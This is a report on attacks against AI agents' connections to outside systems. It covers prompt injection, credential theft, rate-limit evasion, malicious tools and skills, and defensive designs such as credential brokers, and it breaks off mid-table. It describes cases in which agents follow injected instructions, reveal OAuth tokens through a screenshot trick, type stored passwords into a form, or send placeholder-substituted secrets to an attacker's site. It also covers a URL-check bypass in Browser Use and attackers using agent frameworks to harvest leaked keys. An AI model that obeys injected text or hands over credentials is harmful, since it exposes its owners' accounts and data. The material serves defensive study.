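# Attacks on the connections between AI agents and outside systems: credentials, rate limits, interfaces and outputs

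## How an agent reaches outside systems, and where it can be attacked

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions, ordinary code carries them out, and the results go back to the model so it can choose the next action. Companies use agents to answer mail, fill in web forms, query databases and write software. Most of this work happens on other systems, where the agent needs accounts and permissions. The code, protocols and accounts that connect the agent to those systems make up its integration layer, which attackers can target in four ways. They can steal the credentials for the accounts, get around limits on how many requests a user may make, falsify the pages and tools the agent relies on, or extract private data through whatever the agent sends.

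### The loop, the tool call and the Model Context Protocol

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent runs the model in a loop. The survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Dehghantanha, 2026) divides this loop into four steps: plan, select a tool, execute, and update the state. The loop repeats until the agent meets its goal, uses up its budget, or refuses to continue.

A tool is a function that the developer makes available to the model, such as one that sends an email or queries a database. The developer describes each tool and its arguments to the model in plain language. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured request that names the tool and fills in its arguments, which for an email are the recipient, subject and body. The surrounding software extracts this request from the model's output, runs the function, and adds the result to the context,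 the text that the model reads next. The context also holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool descriptions, and the model receives all of it as a single stream.

Until late 2024, developers mostly wrote a separate connector for each pairing of application and tool. In November 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents discover and call tools offered by separate servers. An MCP server is a program, on the same machine or a remote one, that makes a capability available in the standard form. Whoever runs a customer database can write one MCP server for it, and any application that supports the protocol can then use the database.

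The Model Context Protocol's documentation defines three roles. The host is the application the user runs. It keeps the full conversation and enforces consent. The host creates one client for each server, and the client passes messages between the two. The server lists its tools when a client asks, runs them when the model calls them, and returns the results. By design, a server receives only the information it needs and cannot see into other servers. This separation ends at the host, which puts the results from all the servers into one context for a model that can call any server's tools.

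### One support mail, from arrival to reply

Suppose a company uses an agent, "the assistant", to handle its support mail. The assistant can read the inbox, look up customers in a database, browse the web and send replies. A customer writes that her parcel has not arrived and includes a link to the carrier's tracking page.

The host places her email in the context, below the company's standing instructions. The model writes a call to the lookup tool with her email address as the argument. The database's MCP server runs the query and returns her name, home address and order number. Next the model calls the browser. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025), a threat model for agents that operate a web browser, describes two main ways such an agent reads a page: software extracts the page's underlying structure as text, or a vision model works from an image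 of the rendered page. Either way, the model now has the tracking status. It writes a reply and calls the mail tool, the mail service delivers the message, and the loop ends.

Nearly every step needs a credential, a piece of data that shows a service that a request comes from someone with permission. The database takes an API key, a long secret string that a service issues to a program. (An application programming interface, or API, is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs.) The mail service uses OAuth, a standard that lets the owner of an account authorize a program to act on it without handing over the password. Once the owner approves, the service issues a token with a scope, the set of operations that the token permits, such as reading and sending mail but not deleting it. OAuth tokens are usually bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, without further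 proof of identity. Plain API keys work the same way.

Developers decide where these secrets are stored. In a careful design, the database's MCP server holds the key and adds it to the query after the model has written its call, so the key never enters the context. Many designs are less careful. Mudryi and colleagues point out that credential stores are often plain files inside the container, the walled-off environment where the browser runs, so one escape exposes all of them.

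In its May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the US National Security Agency notes that authorization under the protocol is optional, and that the specification relies on bearer tokens without defining how to refresh, revoke or expire them. The agency also gives an example of a scope that is far too broad. Users gave the MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub blanket access, which let malicious or compromised tools read private repositories and publish the contents in public ones. The guidance predates a July 2026 revision that removed sessions from the protocol, so its warnings about hijacked sessions apply more to older versions than to the current one, but a stolen bearer token is still as useful to an attacker as before.

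Outside services count requests to enforce rate limits, which cap how many requests an identity may make in a period. The mail service may count the assistant's messages per account, the model's provider may count its requests per key, and a website may count its visits per network address. These services attribute every request to the assistant and cannot tell which customer's mail triggered it, so if a thousand strangers write in one morning, the resulting requests all count against the same limits.

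The assistant sends data out through its tool calls as well as its replies. When it opens a web page, the site's operator receives the full address requested, including anything the model wrote into it. The logs of the assistant's work hold another copy of the data, often accessible to people who have no reason to see the customer's file.

### Why text can change what the assistant does

An ordinary script could do much of this job with the same accounts. It might match the sender to an order, fetch the status and fill in a template, and barring a bug, it would perform the same steps in the same order whatever the customer wrote. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers on agent security, describes two differences between agents and traditional software. Programmers largely fix the workflow of traditional software in advance,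 while an agent decides its workflow as it goes, based on its input. In traditional software, the programming language, its types and its access controls also regulate where data may travel, while in an agent any input can influence any output.

Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in material the agent reads, which the model then follows as if it were an instruction from its user. A stranger can put this text in an email to the support address or on a web page the assistant will open, without having an account anywhere.

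Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the site runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection because they receive instructions and data in the same stream. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre calls these systems "inherently confusable" in its December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. The centre reasons that when a model can call tools, the worst an injection can do is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. It therefore advises designers to focus more on deterministic safeguards, which are limits that ordinary code enforces on the system's actions, than on keeping hostile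 text away from the model.

Suppose a stranger's email gets the assistant to fetch another customer's record and send it to him. The stranger has no access to the database, but the assistant does. Each request it makes carries a valid credential from a legitimate account, so there is no basis for the database or the mail service to reject it. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because someone tricks it into using its legitimate authority on his behalf.

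Models ignore many injected instructions. Researchers measure how often attacks work with the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that reach the attacker's goal. Mudryi and colleagues cite an example from AgentDojo, a benchmark that confronts agents with injected instructions, in which a GPT-4 agent had an attack success rate of about 8% with a separate detector for such text and about 25% without it. Even an 8% rate is a serious risk because an attacker can send many emails for free. If each of twenty emails has an independent 8% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81%. Real attempts are seldom independent, since a model that ignores a message once will probably ignore an identical one, but an attacker can also vary the wording and learn from failures, which a fixed test set does not capture. Dehghantanha recommends running each test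 case several times and counting it as a success for the attacker if any trial succeeds.

### The four attacks on the assistant

The assistant's mailbox token is more useful to an attacker than any single reply from the assistant. Until the token expires or someone revokes it, the attacker can use it to read the company's mail from their own machine and no longer needs to trick the assistant.

Rate limits fail when one attacker looks like many users. Mudryi and colleagues illustrate this with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, that rotates through 1,000 network addresses and drives an agent to 50,000 tool calls a minute. That is 50 calls a minute from each address, which a per-address limit might well allow. An attacker can also stay within the limits by sending a few emails that each trigger a long, expensive task. This is called denial of wallet when the aim is to run up the victim's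 metered costs.

Whoever controls the tracking page determines what information the assistant gets about the parcel. The page may contain a prompt injection, but it can do harm without one. For example, it could show a false notice of unpaid customs duty with a payment link. The notice contains no instructions to the assistant, but the assistant may pass it on to the customer under the company's name. This is called interface manipulation. It also includes tool poisoning, in which an attacker puts instructions in a tool's description, where the user may not see them.

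Exfiltration is moving data to a place where its owner did not allow it to go. Data can leave in the assistant's reply, if the model includes a record that belongs to someone else. It can also leave in the address of a web page that the assistant opens, in which case no suspicious mail appears in the outbox.

### How published threat models arrange them

Mudryi and colleagues sort the parts of a browsing agent into the seven layers of MAESTRO, a threat-modelling framework that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published in 2025. They list threats for each layer and grade each threat by its estimated likelihood and impact. The table below condenses their layer table and adds some of the threats they list.

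| Layer | Parts of a browsing agent | Threats listed there, with severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | Language model, image encoder | Prompt injection (critical) |
| 2. Data operations | Page content, screenshots, cookies, stored text | Falsified page structure (critical); invisible overlays that misdirect clicks (medium) |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Prompt templates, the loop, the register of tools | Tool misuse (high); endless loops (high) |
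| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Browser instances, containers, outbound network proxies | Exhaustion of computing resources (high) |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs, traces, replays | Sensitive data in logs (critical) |
| 6. Security and compliance | Credential stores, domain lists, rate-limit enforcers, content filters | Compromise of the credential store (critical); rate-limit bypass (high); filter evasion (high) |
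| 7. Agent ecosystem | Protocols such as MCP, other agents | Groups of agents that each stay under a limit (medium) |

Credentials and rate limits share layer 6, and the falsified interface belongs mostly to layer 2. Exfiltration through the agent's own actions appears in the impact column for threats such as tool misuse and invisible overlays, but has no row of its own. The grades are the judgement of three researchers, who tested only one product in depth, the open-source agent Browser Use, and found ways to bypass its list of permitted sites and extract credentials. The grades are a reasonable guide to what to check, but they are poor evidence of how often each threat occurs.

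Dehghantanha arranges the field differently, with eight entry points for an attacker on one axis and seven goals on the other. The entry point closest to this subject is APIs and cloud services. Attacks there typically depend on an over-broad token, and their consequences include movement from one service to the next and fraudulent bills. The goals include exfiltration and resource abuse. The survey also separates goals that deliver the harm, such as exfiltration, from those that mainly widen an attacker's reach, such as gaining privileges. Under that scheme, the four attacks on the assistant play different roles. A falsified page is a way in, a stolen token adds reach, and leaked data or a ruinous bill is the result, so one can naturally lead to another.

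### Chains of attacks

"Real incidents rarely hinge on a single flaw", Dehghantanha writes, and an attack on the assistant can combine several. An attacker sends an email with a link to a page that contains an injected instruction to look for credentials. The assistant finds a database key in a configuration file and opens a web address that includes the key. The attacker then copies the customer table using a few hundred machines, each of which stays below the rate limit. Kim and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a shorter chain that researchers built against a real product. The agent retrieved a malicious document from a company email and sent sensitive data to the attacker's server, without any action by the user.

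Dehghantanha proposes to measure how exposed a design is to such chains by its privilege-escalation distance. One draws the system as a graph whose arrows run from each part to the parts it can influence, and takes the length of the shortest path from any untrusted input to any privileged action:

PED = min dist(u, π), over all untrusted inputs u and privileged actions π.

The assistant's shortest path has two steps, from the mail to the model and from the model to the mail tool. A check between the model and the tool makes it three. The measure counts barriers but ignores their strength, so a clerk who approves every message unread counts as much as a strict rule in code. It does show that moving the database key out of the assistant's reach, which stops the theft in the long chain above, leaves the path from a stranger's mail to the mail tool at two steps. The assistant can still look up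 a record and send it to the stranger.

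## How an agent's credentials are exposed and stolen

To use the assistant's database key, an attacker needs a copy of it. Copies are easier to find in agents than in ordinary programs because the software around a language model stores and reuses much of the text that passes through it, which can include keys. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from the first careless step to lasting damage into five stages: introduction, propagation, trigger, execution and persistence. Kenney, Ahmadi and their colleagues all work for Corvic AI, which makes a vault for agents' credentials and so has an interest in the problem, but the five stages are an argument that readers can check against any agent.

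### The five stages

Introduction happens when a reusable secret enters text that the model or its host reads. For example, an employee might paste the database key into the assistant's chat after a lookup fails. A secret can also enter through a prompt template, a source file, a notebook, a tool definition or the configuration file of an MCP server. If a developer writes the key into the company's standing instructions, the host sends it to the model with every task.

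A key can spread without an attacker. The host keeps the employee's message in the conversation history, and the logs record it. The key may also end up in the assistant's long-term memory, if it has one, or in a vector store, a database that retrieves text by similarity of meaning. The model may write the key into a script, and if the script fails, the error message may repeat it. Each copy has its own readers and retention period, so an employee who notices the mistake and deletes the message removes only one of them.

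A copy of a credential can be exposed by a prompt injection, a question that gets the model to repeat its standing instructions, or a malicious tool response. An ordinary model error can also expose it without any attack.

At the execution stage, the attacker uses the stolen secret, and the damage depends on its scope. A broad token lets the holder read, change, delete or publish data, run up computing costs, and move on to other systems. The attacker's access can persist because a bearer token works outside the original agent, user and session. Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* points out that API keys often have no expiry date. A stolen key without one works until somebody revokes or regenerates it.

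Kenney and colleagues argue that good design can eliminate the first two stages. If the secret never enters the model's context or any file that the agent can read, most of the places where it could be copied never receive it. This is the idea behind credential brokers, trusted components that add the credential to a request after the agent has made it. The last two stages remain because an agent that holds no secret can still carry out a harmful operation that its account permits.

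Thefts do not always follow the stages in order. A thief who finds a key on a public web page needs no trigger, and a malicious program can read a key that never entered the agent's context.

### Asking the agent for its key

Attackers can sometimes steal a credential just by asking for it. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, has described such a theft from its own account. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server that held an API key for METR's general account with a model developer. The researcher meant the control page to be accessible over the internet, but only after a Google login. The application, much of which an AI had written, had a fail-open fault, meaning that when the login check broke, the page let everyone in. The fault gave no warning, and the page stayed open for several days.

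METR suspects that the attacker found the control page by searching lists of newly registered websites for terms related to language models and agents. The attacker told an agent to reveal its key, added their own login to the server so they could return, and spent three weeks running publicly available models on METR's account. They used credits worth about $600,000, which the developer had given METR for free. The attacker didn't need prompt injection, because anyone who reached the page could give the agent instructions as its user.

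METR also explains why the theft went unnoticed for three weeks. Its evaluations normally consume large volumes of text and produce odd errors, so its staff were used to both. Its dashboard did not show every user the requests that the provider had rejected for exceeding a rate limit. The credits were free, so no bill arrived, and METR could not set a spending cap on that key. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, and an outside security firm confirmed METR's finding that the attacker took nothing beyond the one key. Few victims investigate and publish as METR did, so the case is better evidence of how such a theft works than of how common it is.

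Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, tried similar requests in tests of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that many owners control by chat message. Both work at Okta, which sells login and identity software. In one scenario, the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The owner had given it full access to a Mac, including the Keychain, where the system stores passwords. An attacker had then taken over the owner's account on the messaging service Telegram.

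The testers, playing the attacker, asked the agent to show an OAuth token on the computer's own screen and, for safety, to keep it out of the chat. The agent praised the precaution and complied. The testers then reset the agent, which cleared the conversation from its context, and asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent posted the screenshot, which showed the token, in the chat. Each request looked fairly harmless by itself, and after the reset the agent had no record of the first request to connect with the second.

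Other leaks took less effort. When the testers asked an agent for the token to a test Gmail account, it gave them the token, then warned that the token was now exposed and the user should revoke it. Another agent, running on a small "uncensored" model without the usual safety training, was asked only to fill in an enquiry form on a mock website for a pie business. It put all its stored passwords, keys and tokens into the email field.

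Agents built on Anthropic's models often noticed suspicious questioning and stayed cautious for the rest of the conversation. Kirk told IT Brew in *How Okta exposed open source AI agents' security flaws* that an attacker has to work "long and slow". He and Daly report individual runs without success rates, so the tests show that these leaks can happen but not how often. OpenClaw's design has a more general weakness. When OAuth is not available, the agent can store secrets in an unencrypted configuration file that it can also read, so only the model's judgement protects them.

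An attacker may not need an account that controls the agent to steal credentials. Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action runs a coding agent inside a project's CI/CD workflow, the automated process that tests and releases its software. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) reports that the action could expose the workflow's secrets when the agent processed untrusted content from GitHub, which a stranger can write on a public project.

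### Tools that search for credentials

A tool that runs on the user's machine usually has the same access to files as the agent that calls it. Many developers keep keys in a plain text file with a name ending in ".env". A malicious tool can read that file as soon as the model calls the tool for some innocent purpose, even if the model never mishandles the keys.

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalTool*, measured how cheaply an attacker can produce malicious tools. They had coding models write tools with 13 harmful behaviours, including searching for credentials and misusing them. A checking program ran each tool against fake files and keys and local servers. If the tool failed to do the intended harm or too closely resembled an earlier one, the program rejected it and the model tried again.

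With this loop, three open models with their safety training removed needed on average between 1.2 and 6.8 attempts to produce an acceptable credential-searching tool. Commercial models with their safety training intact also produced working tools for every behaviour, at an average cost of between 1.3 and 3.3 US cents per tool. The cost is more informative than the reported 100% success rate, because a tool was counted only after the checker had accepted it.

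Hu and colleagues assembled two sets of malicious tools. One contains 1,300 standalone tools, 100 for each malicious behaviour. The other contains 5,727 real tools from public marketplaces, each with a harmful function inserted where it always runs. The researchers tested existing detectors on both sets and on benign tools from the same marketplaces. The table gives the results for tools that search for credentials.

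| Detector | Standalone tools missed | Altered real tools missed | Benign repositories flagged, by category |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Bandit | 11% | 5% | 51–82% |
| Semgrep | 100% | 61% | 8–27% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 51% | 67% | 22–47% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 97% | 90% | 0–2% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 84% | 71% | 26–59% |
| Any of the six | 8% | 4% | 51–82% |

VirusTotal combines many antivirus scanners, Bandit and Semgrep look for risky patterns in code, and the other three use language models to examine a tool's code and description. Bandit catches most of the malicious tools but flags over half of the harmless repositories. The Cisco scanner rarely raises a false alarm but misses nine in ten malicious tools. Some detectors do better on the altered tools than on the standalone ones, partly because they would often have flagged the original tools anyway. Two of the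 researchers read 200 of the supposedly benign tools that the combined scanner had flagged and found nothing malicious.

The study does not cover getting people to install the tool, the step that would matter most to an attacker. One way to avoid that step is to take over a package that people already trust. On 17 November 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. The Romanian news site Ziare.com reports in *Un program oficial Microsoft a fost compromis de hackeri* (2026) that the first version ran whenever Python started, even if the developer never used the framework. It tried to collect passwords, access keys and configuration files for services including GitHub, OpenAI and the large cloud providers.

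PyPI's administrators isolated the first version after about 31 minutes. Two minutes later, the attackers published a second, which stayed up for about eight minutes. The package's normal download rate suggests around 150 installations, but nobody has confirmed the number or identified a victim.

### Skills that leak

Carelessly written add-ons outnumber malicious ones. A skill is an add-on that teaches an agent a task, usually by combining written instructions for the model with scripts the agent can run. Many agent frameworks run skills directly on the user's machine, where they can read the same environment variables and configuration files as the agent.

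In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a large open marketplace. They searched the sample for credential-related terms, analysed the instructions and code around each match, and kept 3,156 candidates. They then ran each candidate six times in an isolated container under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with fake credentials that carried a marker unique to that skill. Three runs used an ordinary request, and in the other three the material that the skill processed contained a prompt injection.

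These runs showed signs of a leak in 1,427 skills. Three researchers compared each skill's behaviour with its documentation. They cleared 907 that sent credentials only where their stated purpose required, and confirmed leaks in 520, or 3.1% of the sample. They judged the leaks careless in 437 skills and malicious in 83.

The careless skills contained 1,371 separate issues in four patterns:

- In 1,007 cases the skill exposed credentials in its output, mostly through debugging messages.
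- In 249 cases the developer had written a secret directly into the code, documentation or configuration files.
- In 110 cases the skill passed a secret in the clear, for instance as an argument on the command line.
- In 5 cases a secret remained in leftover files, such as a temporary file or the command history.

Output accounts for so much of the exposure because an agent framework captures whatever a script prints and adds it to the model's context. A developer who prints a token while testing a script expects nobody else to see it. Chen and colleagues found a skill for Google Workspace that printed its OAuth tokens in this way, so anyone who could query the agent could ask for them. In terms of the exposure chain, the debugging message introduces the exposure and the framework immediately propagates it.

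The malicious skills show six further patterns. Remote-control backdoors are the most common, followed by disguised code. The others are credential theft, data exfiltration, cryptocurrency mining and ways of keeping access. One skill offered weather forecasts while its script sent the user's credential file to an attacker. The marketplace removed all 83 malicious skills after Chen and colleagues reported them.

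Chen and colleagues call 466 of the 520 affected skills (89.6%) exploitable because they leaked a credential through some channel while running. The risk depends on who can read that channel. If a personal agent prints a token into its own context, its owner may be the only reader until someone injects instructions into the agent or breaks in. The same skill in the support assistant would make the token accessible to any stranger who writes in. The true share of leaking skills may be above 3.1%, because the code analysis covers only Python and JavaScript and cannot trace a secret after the program copies it into another variable.

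About 72% of the skills with hardcoded secrets have commit messages that mention AI coding assistants, and Chen and colleagues suggest that these assistants spread the practice of hardcoding secrets. This is weak evidence without the same figure for skills that leak no secrets, because most skill developers may use an assistant.

The 83 malicious skills amount to about 5 in every 1,000. If the same rate held for tools, a marketplace that ran all six of Hu and colleagues' detectors over 1,000 of them would catch most of the 5 malicious tools but also flag at least 500 legitimate ones. Only about one alarm in a hundred would point to a malicious tool. This estimate is rough because it applies a rate for skills to tools, but a marketplace would need a person to check each alarm before acting on it.

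### Keys in public files

A developer who connects an agent to an MCP server may write the key directly into the server's configuration file. If the developer then publishes that file with the rest of the project, anyone can read the key. Kenney and colleagues note that OWASP, a software security foundation, includes hardcoded credentials under the first entry in its list of the top ten MCP risks.

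Kenney and colleagues cite GitGuardian's count of 23.8 million hardcoded secrets in code of all kinds that developers published on GitHub during 2024, 25% more than the year before. GitGuardian, which makes software that detects leaked secrets, found at least one in 4.6% of the 69.6 million public repositories it scanned. These are a vendor's own totals, which depend on what the detectors recognize and how they treat duplicates, and some of the secrets may no longer have worked. Still, they show that attackers have a large supply to search. Kenney and colleagues also note that an independent academic study from 2019 found many secrets on GitHub that stayed valid long after they were published.

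Deleting a secret from a file seldom ends the exposure. Git, the version-control system that GitHub uses, keeps earlier versions of every file, so the secret stays in the project's history. It may also remain in forks, which are copies of the repository that other people control. After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with hardcoded credentials, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent forks.

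### Minutes from leak to theft

AI agents can do an attacker's work, which shortens the time between a key leaking and someone using it and gives the owner less chance to notice the leak first. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, an agent framework for security testing, to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. A program uses such a secret to log in as itself, without a human user, so anyone who holds the secret can do whatever the organization has authorized the application to do. In the cases Microsoft observed, the attackers' agents then took various further actions inside the organizations.

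Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) reports that in one of these intrusions, the agent was taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's cloud service for storing secrets, five minutes after the search began. A batch of its requests had failed because they used the wrong version of the interface. About 28 seconds later, the agent succeeded with the right version, without human intervention. The theft also shows how damaging the execution stage can be, since one leaked secret gave access to a store of others.

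The five-minute figure comes from a single observed case and is not an average, as Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) stresses. An FBI alert a few days later reported that some intrusions using ARTEX went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. That is slower, but still faster than many companies would respond. How autonomously the AI acts also varies or is hard to establish. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data in Minutes* describes another intrusion that Microsoft analysed, in which attackers using a similar framework queried an internet provider's subscriber records seven minutes after their first detected activity. Microsoft concluded that AI assisted parts of that operation, but that the evidence did not establish complete autonomy.

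In a GitGuardian test, which Help Net Security also describes, researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated repository, some in its history and on side branches. An ARTEX agent found eight of the nine in every run in which it investigated the repository. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when asked only for a general security assessment with no mention of credentials. One key it found had been added in one revision and deleted in the next. The model refused to use the keys, so the test measures only discovery, the first step in credential theft. GitGuardian has an interest in the result, but the agent used only standard developer commands, not special software for finding secrets.

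At this speed, an attacker can do damage before a company cleans up. PyPI's administrators isolated the first malicious version of Microsoft Agent Framework in 31 minutes, which is quick by ordinary standards but about six times as long as the agent in Microsoft's case took to reach the vault. GitHub's documentation, as Infobae reports it, advises owners to replace an exposed credential immediately and treats removing it from the history as secondary. If the credential has been public for even an hour, the owner also has reason to check the logs of every service it opens, because a thief may already have created another way in, as METR's attacker did on the researcher's server.

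## Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

An owner may have only minutes to notice a leak, so it is safer if the agent never holds the key. Developers have two main designs for this. In placeholder substitution, the model works with a stand-in name, and the agent's own software swaps in the real secret at the last moment. A credential broker adds the secret only after the request leaves the agent, and only for one destination the owner fixed in advance.

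Both designs keep the secret out of the model's context, where exposure often begins. Simple placeholders let the model decide where the secret goes, while a broker leaves that decision to the owner. This difference largely determines whether a prompt injection can steal the secret. Neither design is standard practice yet. Kim and colleagues note that dedicated vaults can keep tokens away from an agent's code, but that agent software still handles secrets in ad hoc ways.

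### Placeholder substitution

Suppose the support assistant has to log in to the carrier's website to see a parcel's history. With placeholder substitution, the login takes four steps:

1. The company gives the agent software a list that pairs names with secrets, for instance "carrier_password" with the actual password. The list stays on the company's own systems.
2. The software sends the model the task, the text of the login page and the names, without the secrets.
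3. The model writes a tool call that types "carrier_password" into the password field.
4. The software recognizes the name, replaces it with the password and carries out the action in the browser.

The model writes a name that stands for the password, and the software replaces it with the password. The model's provider never receives the password, and the password does not enter the conversation history. Mudryi and colleagues credit this technique to Browser Use, the open-source agent they examined. It works with ordinary login forms and needs no change to the website. The researchers also note that a model's output can vary, so it may write the wrong name in a field, and the software will then insert whatever secret that name stands for.

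The more serious weakness is in the fourth step. The software looks for a name in the model's output, but the technique itself doesn't check which site will receive the secret. The model chooses the site, and pages written by strangers can influence that choice.

### How it failed in Browser Use

Browser Use could restrict the agent to a list of permitted sites. Mudryi and colleagues read the source code of version 0.1.44 and concluded that the developers had probably meant the list to protect the stored secrets, but they found no code connecting the two. If the owner left the list empty, the agent could visit any address.

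The check against this list had a flaw, now recorded as CVE-2025-47241 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Before opening a page, the software took the part of the address that names the destination, cut it at the first colon, and compared the text before the colon with the list. The cut was meant to remove the port number, which follows a colon after the site's name. However, this part of an address can also begin with a username and password, which are separated by a colon too. If an attacker put the name of a permitted site where the username belongs, the check treated it as the destination and approved the address. The browser read the address correctly and went to the real destination.

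In the demonstration, the real destination was a service on the agent's own machine, which a stranger on the internet could not normally reach. The developers fixed the check in version 0.1.45. CIRCL's *GHSA-x39x-9qw5-ghrf* (2025), a database entry from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists every earlier version as affected.

Mudryi and colleagues rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical) because it disabled the project's only security mechanism. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it 4.0 (medium), perhaps because an attacker can't steal anything with the flaw alone. The flaw becomes much more dangerous if the attacker can also steer the agent.

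Mudryi and colleagues showed that an attacker could manipulate an agent whose model sees only placeholders for credentials. They gave the agent placeholders for a test username and password and asked it to read the problem reports (issues) on a GitHub project. One issue contained a prompt injection that told the agent to collect every placeholder in its context and submit them all on another website. The software replaced the placeholders with the real values before it acted, so the attacker's site would receive the actual credentials.

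The attack did not need the faulty address check, because the demonstration agent had no list of permitted sites. Browser Use also made the injection easier by placing the page's text at the end of the prompt, where models tend to give it extra weight, and by not warning the model about commands in pages in its standing instructions. Mudryi and colleagues rated the problem 8.8, a high score, but list no CVE number for it and report no fix.

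The demonstration used GPT-4o in 2025, and Mudryi and colleagues give no success rate. A newer model might ignore the same text, but the software would still fill in the secret whenever a model complied. A correct list of permitted sites would have blocked the attacker's page, but would not have stopped the agent from typing the placeholder into a public comment form on a permitted site.

### Credential brokers

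A broker takes the choice of destination away from the model. When the assistant looks up a customer, the request now takes the following path:

1. The company stores the database key with the broker, along with the one destination that may receive it and the place in the request where the database expects it.
2. The model writes a tool call that names the connection, such as "customer database", and the query. The call contains neither a key nor a name that stands for one.
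3. The agent's software sends the request to the broker.
4. The broker compares the destination with the stored one. If they differ, it refuses the request or sends it on without the key.
5. If they match, the broker adds the key, sends the request and returns the response to the agent.

An injection like the one in the Browser Use demonstration could still change what the model asks for, but it could not change which destination each key is paired with, because the model has no access to that record. The attacker's site would receive a request without a key, or no request.

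The broker also has to identify the program making a request. If the agent needed a password for the broker, that password would be one more credential to steal. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype broker that runs on the same machine as the agent and uses the operating system to identify the process connecting to it. This works as long as the attacker does not control the machine, and the paper excludes attackers who do. *aiAuthZ* (2026) proposes a gateway that keeps the secrets and access rules in a separate trust domain from the agent's machine.

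Solving this login problem does not by itself keep secrets away from the agent. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, describes how HashiCorp's Vault, a store for secrets, now accepts a cryptographic identity that a program already holds, so the program needs no extra password. But the agent still retrieves the secrets from the store, and an attacker can then use prompt injection to ask for them.

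### Testing a vault from the inside

Kenney and colleagues tested whether code in an agent's environment could find a key that a broker holds. They tested Corvic Security Vault, which their employer makes. On 27 September 2026 they ran test scripts in the vault's sandbox, the isolated environment where its agents execute code. The scripts looked for the key directly, so the result does not depend on how well a model resists persuasion.

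Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments, each giving the sandbox access to one connector (the vault's record of a service, its destination and its key). One connector led to GitHub and the other to FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Before running the scripts, they wrote down the outcome they expected from each of 16 probes.

The positive control was a GitHub request that had to succeed. GitHub returned the account's identity although the script contained no key, so the vault must have added one. The negative controls were requests to places that should not receive the key. Three echo services, websites that send back whatever request they receive, showed no sign of it, and OpenAI's interface replied that authentication was missing. The controls are convincing only together, because a sandbox that could never authenticate anywhere would also leak nothing.

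Other probes searched the sandbox itself. None of its 20 environment variables appeared to hold a credential, and none of 12 common credential files existed. The script's copy of the GitHub request contained no key, which indicates that the vault adds it outside the process. Two addresses where programs on cloud machines can get the machine's credentials did not respond within six seconds. All 16 probes produced the expected result.

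The FRED connector did not work, however, because the vault was set up to send the key in a header, a labelled line sent with a request, while FRED requires it as a parameter in the address. FRED rejected the request and no key leaked. Kenney and colleagues scored this failure separately from security, so it does not reduce the security score of 16 out of 16. They conclude that storing keys centrally does not guarantee that each connection is configured correctly.

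The failure also weakens part of the evidence. No FRED request ever succeeded with a key, so the echo services in that experiment may have given clean results because the vault withheld the key from the wrong destinations, or because it wasn't adding a key to any request. Only the GitHub experiment rules out the second explanation.

Kenney and colleagues list what they did not test:

- redirects, in which a permitted site forwards a request elsewhere
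- DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes which machine a site's name leads to
- theft of OAuth tokens while the vault renews them
- MCP sessions and browser tools
- a permitted destination that an attacker has taken over

Redirects and DNS rebinding matter because a request may reach a different destination from the one the software approved, as with Browser Use. The tests also included no repeated trials or heavy loads, and Kenney and colleagues did not verify the vault's encryption, its separation of customers or the completeness of its logs. They consider the most valuable extension to be running an established prompt-injection benchmark against agents that use the vault.

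### Three other designs and their evidence

CapSeal gives the agent permission for one narrow kind of action instead of a key. For example, the agent might ask to send requests to one path on one site. If the broker's rules allow it, the agent receives a handle that works only in the current session, for a limited time and number of calls. For SSH, the usual protocol for controlling another machine remotely, the broker runs an approved command itself.

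*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a security architecture for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. A second container, called a sidecar, runs beside the agent's container and holds all the agent's keys. The agent sends requests to the sidecar, which adds the right key and forwards them.

*Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026), a runtime that executes coding agents' commands, combines placeholders with a broker. The agent sees only placeholders, and a proxy outside its sandbox replaces each one with the real token if the destination matches the one set for that secret. The operating system blocks connections that would bypass the proxy.

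| Design | What its makers measured | What they only designed or left for later |
|---|---|---|
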